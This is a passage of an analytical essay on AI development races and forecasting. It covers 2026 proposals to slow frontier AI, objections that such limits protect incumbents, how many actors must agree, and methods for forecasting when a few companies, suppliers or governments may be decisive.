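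American protection reduced what Japan and South Korea would have gained by building nuclear weapons. A government that wanted others to slow their AI development might similarly have to offer them access to its own systems, or protection from AI-assisted attacks. Limits on AI would be harder to inspect than limits on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they can't tell from outside whether it is serving customers or training a new model. Training a given AI model also gets many times easier every few years, unlike making the material for a bomb.

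### What the proposals of 2026 would restrain

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted a way to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Governments could share some of the cost of preparing such tools. A country that helped to develop them would lose little if others refused, but the holdout problem would begin once somebody used them.

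Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on September 12. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the general idea. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) describes three stages: independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among laboratories in democracies, and eventually an international agreement that includes China.

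In a second essay on November 30, Amodei outlined possible legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the legislation would require risk assessments before training, outside tests with government power to block unsafe models, and employee-level access for evaluators. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might hold out and build advanced AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which would have to withstand holdouts for much longer.

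How much time a company loses during the waiting period depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose the model would make research 20% faster than its predecessor. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 75 days with the new model, so it loses 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 45 days. The rule would therefore delay research only slightly while AI contributes modestly to it, and more as AI's contribution grows. The growing delay is useful for safety, but it also means that companies would be most tempted to cheat when the rule mattered most. A company could break the rule privately by giving the model to its own researchers, so embedded evaluators would need to be able to see internal use.

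Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for new models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety research. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Its rivals have kept releasing models, including four from Google between mid-October and November 18. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint makes its rivals slow down somewhat, but it is too early to tell whether Anthropic's restraint will have that effect.

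President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

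The accord contains no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Better safety work might still help. If each laboratory in the model had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising their research from 50% of compute to 75%. With the same share of compute devoted to safety and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Companies probably found the accord easy to sign because keeping it does little to weaken their competitive position.

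### Would a speed limit protect the incumbents?

Critics see proposals like Amodei's as a way for leading companies to protect themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that the companies able to afford many lawyers would write the rules and shut everyone else out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories have already complained about a voluntary review framework that the largest companies worked out with the government in August.

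Fixed costs partly support this objection. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but 4% of the revenue of one with $500 million. A limit on the pace of research also protects whoever is ahead when it begins. And competitors who are allowed to meet to agree on that pace could use the meetings to discuss prices. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that antitrust enforcers might not allow such coordination.

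According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly answered that rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, similarly bases its audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources. This would protect most startups but not a company about to catch up with the leaders, which is the kind of competitor the leaders have most reason to fear.

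Exemptions can also create holdouts. As training gets cheaper, a company below the revenue threshold might build a model as dangerous as the leaders' models were a few years earlier. A threshold based on what a model can do would deal with this better, but regulators would have to test many more companies' models.

In the race models, fewer competitors often means less danger, which is awkward for the critics. In Gan's model, for example, two laboratories race more slowly than three. A government could get the same benefit without protecting anyone's market share by limiting the speed of all developers and leaving entry open. It could also have public officials set the pace instead of the companies, which would reduce the antitrust problem. Le Pogam replies that nobody has explained who would keep the officials honest.

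### How many would have to agree?

How many developers must take part depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A group can slow down without being overtaken for about as long as its lead over the best developer outside the group. Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The comparison of public models in December 2026 put the American lead over China at about three months.

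A leading company can therefore delay a model by a few weeks without falling far behind, as Anthropic is doing. But the world will get the capability at almost the same time, because a rival will soon supply it. To delay the frontier by several months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all have to slow down, and probably Meta and SpaceXAI too. These are the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates, and all are American-owned, so a single federal law could bind them. The US government has already delayed models. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. But stopping a release is easier than limiting research that outsiders can't see.

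The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than either estimate of the lead over China. A delay that long would probably require China's agreement or a way to keep Chinese developers further behind. The lead could last somewhat longer than it seems, because followers have been learning from the leaders' models and would have less to copy during a slowdown, but relying on that for two years would be risky.

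Restraint is much easier to achieve if it depends on two governments rather than on every company. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a voluntary promise, all five would keep it 59% of the time. Two equally reliable governments would both keep theirs 81% of the time, provided each could control its own companies. But neither government has shown much interest in restraint. Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

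A slowdown lasting five or ten years would need more participants, because other countries could develop the same capabilities as training became cheaper. The United States and China could delay this by jointly controlling the supply of chips, but they would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

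## How should forecasts allow for a few decisive actors?

Many forecasts of AI extend a trend in computing power or test scores without considering who will continue it. That is reasonable if another company would quickly take the place of any that fell behind. But if a single company, supplier or government could change the trend, the forecast should account for its choices. Forecasters can do this in several ways, each of which overlooks something.

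### Extending the total

The simplest method is to extend a total's past growth, adjusting for known limits. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI, does this for the power capacity of the world's AI data centres. Capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Yearly growth has slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold, and the forecasters expect it to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because lithography machines are scarce. That gives about 370 gigawatts in 2031.

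They also checked whether the machines could make that many chips. About 700 of the most advanced machines should exist by 2031, enough in theory to produce 780–870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, those chips would provide 390–430 gigawatts, so 370 gigawatts is feasible.

The forecast treats ASML, the only maker of these machines, as a limit on growth and not as a company that makes decisions. It doesn't model anyone else's decisions either. A trend reflects what all the actors did in the past, so extending it assumes that they will keep behaving in much the same way.

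Forecasters can struggle to know which trend to extend even when nobody changes their behaviour. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster than before for about a year, and nobody knew whether that would last. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to often picking numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

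### When the average describes neither future

Todd's halfway numbers were a compromise between two futures, and neither trend would have produced them. The same thing happens with leads. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the leading country's advantage closes within ten years, so that it has the same AI capacity as its rival, and a 30% chance that the advantage compounds until it has ten times as much. The average is:

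0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7

With these odds, the leader has on average 3.7 times its rival's capacity, but that ratio occurs in neither future. A rival that prepared for it would waste effort in the first future and be badly unprepared in the second. The average also depends on the scale, since averaging the logarithms of the two ratios gives a lead of about 2. The median is 1, which doesn't reflect the dangerous future at all.

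It is better to publish both futures with their odds. RAND's simulations of economic leads had this split shape too.

### Modelling actors separately

A forecaster can instead predict each actor's share and check the shares against the total. In Europe 2031's main forecast, Europe has slightly more than 5% of world AI compute in 2031, China about 15%, the United States a little under 70%, and everyone else about 11%. The European figure comes from a list of existing and announced data centres.

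The forecasters then suppose that Europe decides to aim for 15% of world compute. The world total in 2031 stays about the same, because chip factories are already working near full capacity and sell everything they make. The American share falls by about 9 percentage points and China's by about 1.5, and most of the rest of Europe's gain comes from countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Europe's choice would therefore be pivotal for its own share but not for the world total.

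A country's share of world AI compute depends on the unit of measurement. China has about 11% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips need more electricity for the same work. Announced data centres may also never open. A less obvious danger is that if forecasters in America, Europe and the Gulf each extrapolate from local announcements, their forecasts may together require more chips than the world can produce. Europe 2031 avoids this by fixing the world total first, but then no region can change the total much, though it concedes that faster grid connections in Europe might bring some data centres into use earlier.

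### A forecast that rests on one laboratory

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, models how the leading AI company's progress would speed up as AI took over its research. In November 2026 the group changed its forecasts sharply, mostly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

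All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it without any human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

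They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
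| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, or METR measured it badly, several of the dates would be wrong at once. METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at both ends of that range, AI alone speeds up progress about 1.2-fold at the low end and more than twofold at the high end. The low figure would mean that little had changed since May, for which Lifland and colleagues assume the same value. Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within METR's team.

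The last row of the table uses a conditional forecast, which the forecasters made by generating many possible paths with the group's model and discarding those that didn't fit the new evidence. With Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, AI sped up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 in fewer than 4% of paths. A thousand runs would therefore leave fewer than 40 paths, and these would come from a part of the model that its makers had thought they would probably never need.

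The group had been updating its forecasts regularly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, less than three months before the surprise, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

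One surprise should reduce confidence in a model but doesn't discredit it, since anyone who makes 25 forecasts at 4% should expect about one of those events to happen. Suppose a reader had thought the model 80% likely to be sound, and had put the chance of such a speed-up at 30% if it wasn't. The probability that the model was sound and the speed-up happened was then 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, and the probability that the model was unsound and the speed-up happened was 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the reader's confidence should fall from 80% to about 35%. Lifland and colleagues themselves discuss why the model went wrong but reach no firm conclusion.

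Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He advises rejecting any plan that fails if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and any plan that fails if it doesn't.

The world may get its first superhuman researcher before the date forecast for Anthropic, because the first arrival follows the best-shot rule and rivals can only make it earlier. Anthropic's date is also little evidence of whether Anthropic is pivotal. If three companies each have an independent 40% chance of success in 2027, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%, and closing one company lowers it only to 64%. If the three would all succeed or all fail together, the chance is 40% whether or not one of them closes. A forecaster needs evidence about the other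 companies to choose between these cases.

### Scenarios

Scenario planners don't try to predict. In the usual procedure, described in O’Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*, they choose two important uncertainties, cross them to get four futures, and look for a strategy that works reasonably well in all of them. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, applies this to the AI market. One uncertainty is how interchangeable models will become, and the other is how much capital it will take to build a competitive one:

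| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable models** | *Generic AI*: the value moves to applications and distribution | *Brent Crude AI*: a few very large companies sell nearly identical models, and the value concentrates in infrastructure |
| **Distinct models** | *Specialized Frontiers*: companies with special data keep leads in their own fields | *Big AI*: each generation costs more, and a few developers collect the profits |

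The two uncertainties roughly match the two parts of the replacement test, which are how easily customers can switch to a rival and how easily a new rival can appear. A general-purpose frontier developer is hardest to replace in Big AI, the only scenario that Gahntz thinks would justify the leading developers' valuations. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, so someone who can't decide which is most likely has more reason to watch TSMC than OpenAI.

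Gahntz advises governments to plan for several futures and favours policies that work in most of them, such as making it cheaper to change cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. This advice is useful when nobody knows the odds, but combining two uncertainties into four scenarios doesn't show how likely each one is, and they need not be equally likely. Companies can also move the market from one scenario to another. For example, a leading developer that released its best model's weights would push the market towards interchangeable models.

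Other planners treat the number of powerful actors as one of the uncertainties. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, combines fast or gradual progress with a single dominant actor or many competing ones, then adds other factors to produce five scenarios with two endings each. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six uncertainties into five stories. Even with only two possible values for each uncertainty, there would be 64 combinations, 59 of them without a story.

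A single detailed scenario leaves out even more, but readers can check it against events. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

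The 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and it obscured how much AI was speeding up AI research, which mattered most to the scenario. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of the predicted amount. Yet in November the group estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up rose very quickly in 2026 or one of the estimates was badly wrong.

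### Why stories about named companies mislead

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, even if every detail is plausible. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has about a 35% chance of being right throughout. Lifland acknowledged this in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thought working through specific events was valuable even if the particular story was unlikely.

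Readers often judge a detailed forecast more likely than a general one, because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion followed by a suspension is only one of the ways relations could be suspended.

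Real facts can make an invented story more convincing. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, says that true figures give the fictional Europe 2031 scenario "a documentary feel". The scenario came out one day before Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models, and within days it was among the year's most discussed papers. The coincidence made the story more memorable, but one matching event is only weak evidence for its predictions about the next five years.

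Stories about one company also draw attention away from others that could take its place. *AI 2027* depends on at least one developer devoting most of its resources to building AI for its own use, but that developer doesn't have to be OpenAI. An early objection, reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki, was that OpenAI, the most likely candidate, was talking more about consumer revenue. Anthropic, however, concentrated on coding agents that speed up research, and by September 2026 it had annualised revenue of about $65 billion, according to Todd, compared with the $38 billion that *AI 2027* had predicted for the largest company. A forecast about "the leading developer", unlike one about OpenAI, still applies if another company takes the lead.

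### Conditional questions

Forecasters can also ask what would happen if a particular condition held. Economists led by Ezra Karger put such questions to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast economic growth in each case. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, they expected almost no extra growth from slow progress and 0.1–0.2 percentage points a year from moderate progress. They expected a substantial boost from rapid progress, but only the AI specialists thought growth might exceed 4% a year.

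Forecasters may disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how improvement will affect the economy. Asking them to forecast growth on the condition that AI progresses rapidly separates these disagreements, which a single growth forecast would mix together. But rapid progress isn't anybody's decision, so the answers don't show how much any government or company matters. To show that, the condition has to be an action, such as Congress passing a law that limits the pace of frontier research.

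Forecasters cannot ask about every possible action. In its 2024 report *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of choosing questions. Interviewers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which future events would most change their minds about AI risk, and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. Questions from the interviews that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. This result is encouraging, but it rests on the judgement of eight people and measures how much they expect to change their minds, not whether their forecasts would become more accurate.

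### Expert panels and their records

Panels combine the views of many people who may have different actors in mind. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders and superforecasters for predictions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 in mid-2026. LEAP requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction properly.

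Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the survey asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers at frontier companies were probably under-represented, because the survey drew on academic publications and these companies publish less than they used to. If a few companies hold most of the relevant information, a broad survey can miss it.

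A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. If the two shares are equal, the whole panel's standard deviation is √2 (about 1.4) times that of a typical member, so a reader who consulted one confident expert would get too narrow a range.

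Most of the forecasts that can already be checked were too slow, as these examples from Lifland and Kokotajlo and Todd show:

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on a software test by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
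| Most LEAP forecasters: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| AI researchers: when AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

LEAP's experts were closer on mathematics, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress most, and that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Company leaders have private information and a financial interest in optimism, so their forecasts may be less accurate in a downturn.

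Superforecasters have done better on a wider range of subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were about as accurate as subject experts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Neither result is much evidence of who is best at predicting which company or law will matter.

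In a Delphi study, another kind of panel, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. Without new safeguards, the experts gave competitive races between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical safeguards, their estimate for races fell to 10% or less, but their estimate for extreme centralisation of power stayed above 10%. They evidently thought races were easier to make safe than concentrated power. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the percentages cover very different events. Saeri and colleagues present them as a summary of beliefs, not as tested frequencies.

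### Policy games

In a policy game, experts have to respond to a rival's moves, which they rarely have to do on a panel. Intelligence Rising, the best-known policy game about AI, divides players into teams that represent governments and technology companies. Each turn, the teams invest in research, negotiate and make policy, and a facilitator decides what happens as AI becomes more capable.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Teams often raced, which made the situation less stable. They also made international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was important because a team could lose its advantage if someone stole its technology. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

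A game can reveal a response that nobody writing a forecast alone would have considered, such as a government nationalising a company after a theft, but it is a poor source of probabilities. If half of the 43 games had ended in an agreement, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, and the result would still come from players who risk nothing by losing. The designers also decide in advance what research can achieve and which teams to include. If no team plays ASML or the Netherlands, the players can't discover that a maker of chipmaking machines was decisive.

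### How much does one choice explain?

A forecaster who has conditional forecasts can calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from one actor's choice. Suppose a developer is equally likely to proceed with a new generation of models or to pause. An outcome such as an index of AI capability averages 10 if the developer proceeds and 4 if it pauses, with a standard deviation of 2 in either case.

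The overall average is 7, and each case's average is 3 away from it, so the variance between the cases is 3² = 9. The variance within each case is 2² = 4. The developer's choice therefore explains:

9/(9 + 4) = 9/13 ≈ 69%

Learning the developer's choice would remove 69% of the variance in this forecast, but that doesn't mean the developer controls 69% of the future. If the chance of a pause were 5% instead of 50%, the variance due to the choice would be 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1.71, and the share would fall to 30%. If the developer were certain to proceed, the share would be zero. A pause would lower the outcome by 6 at all three probabilities. An actor can therefore be pivotal even though its choice explains almost none of the variance, because everybody already knows what it will do.

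The calculation also can't show that the choice causes the difference. Suppose the developer pauses only when research reaches a technical dead end, and the outcome is then about 4 whether it pauses or not. Otherwise the developer proceeds and the outcome is about 10, but rivals would have produced the same result without it. The share is still 69%, yet the developer's choice has no effect. To treat that share as the developer's influence, the forecaster has to assume that changing only the choice would move the outcome from one average to the other.

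Estimating how rivals would respond makes that assumption more realistic. If they would make up two thirds of the lost progress, a pause reduces the outcome from 10 to 8 instead of 4. With even odds, the variance between the cases is 1, and the share falls to 20%.

### Why a short record can mislead

Some outcomes have heavy tails, which means that rare extreme events account for much of the average. The average over a short record of such outcomes is usually far from the true average. Suppose AI accidents cost $1 billion in 99 years out of 100 and $1 trillion in the remaining year. The true average is about $11 billion a year. A ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no trillion-dollar year, and its average would then be $1 billion, eleven times too low. If it contains one, its average is about $101 billion, nine times too high. A record would have to cover about 300 years to have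 a 95% chance of including even one extreme year.

Actors' influence may be distributed in a similar way. Most companies' decisions change little because other companies would fill their place, but an occasional decision might change a great deal. ChatGPT came out only four years ago, so the record is too short to show that decisive deployments don't happen. The record also contains a few striking cases, which can make decisive deployments seem more common than they are.

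The same problem affects forecasters' track records. In the example, a forecaster who always predicted $1 billion would be exactly right in nine decades out of ten and look better than one who correctly warned of a 1% yearly risk. A good short-term record is therefore more useful for judging forecasts of ordinary progress than forecasts of domination or catastrophe. To forecast domination or catastrophe, a forecaster also has to work out what steps would lead to it and which of them have already happened somewhere.

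### A procedure

The methods can be combined. Suppose somebody wants to forecast how much the world's AI compute will grow in 2027.

1. **List the candidates by role, then by name.** For compute they include the largest maker of advanced chips (TSMC), the largest user of compute among developers (OpenAI) and the government that licenses most chip exports (the United States). Starting from roles brings in suppliers and regulators that a list of famous companies would miss.
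2. **Apply the replacement test over the period of the forecast.** If OpenAI closed, the owners of its chips would rent them to someone else, so it drops off this list. It might stay on a list for a different outcome. An export ban would mostly change where the chips went. Nobody could replace TSMC within a year, so it stays.
3. **Forecast the outcome under each choice or event.** The forecaster might expect world compute to grow 2.5-fold if TSMC's factories run normally and 1.1-fold if they stop for the year. The cause needs attention too, because a war that closed the factories would probably disrupt shipping and electricity supplies as well.
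4. **Combine the cases without hiding them.** With a 2% chance of a stoppage, average growth is 0.98 × 2.5 + 0.02 × 1.1 ≈ 2.47-fold. That is almost the same as the normal case, so publishing only the average would conceal the most important thing the forecaster had found.
5. **Name in advance the observations that would change the weights.** For TSMC, these could include military activity around Taiwan, which would change the odds of a stoppage, and the output of advanced factories elsewhere, which would change its effect.

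The earlier example, in which a lead had a 30% chance of compounding, illustrates the last step. Suppose the forecaster thinks that a compounding lead has an 80% chance of widening over the next year, and that a closing lead has a 30% chance of widening anyway, through luck with release dates. If the lead widens, the weights are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for compounding and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for closing, so the chance that it is compounding rises to 53%. If it doesn't widen, that chance falls to 11%.

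The most useful new evidence for the AI Futures Project's forecast would be an independent study like METR's at a second company. Finding a similar speed-up at OpenAI or Google would support an early date for a superhuman AI researcher and make it less likely that the date depends on Anthropic.
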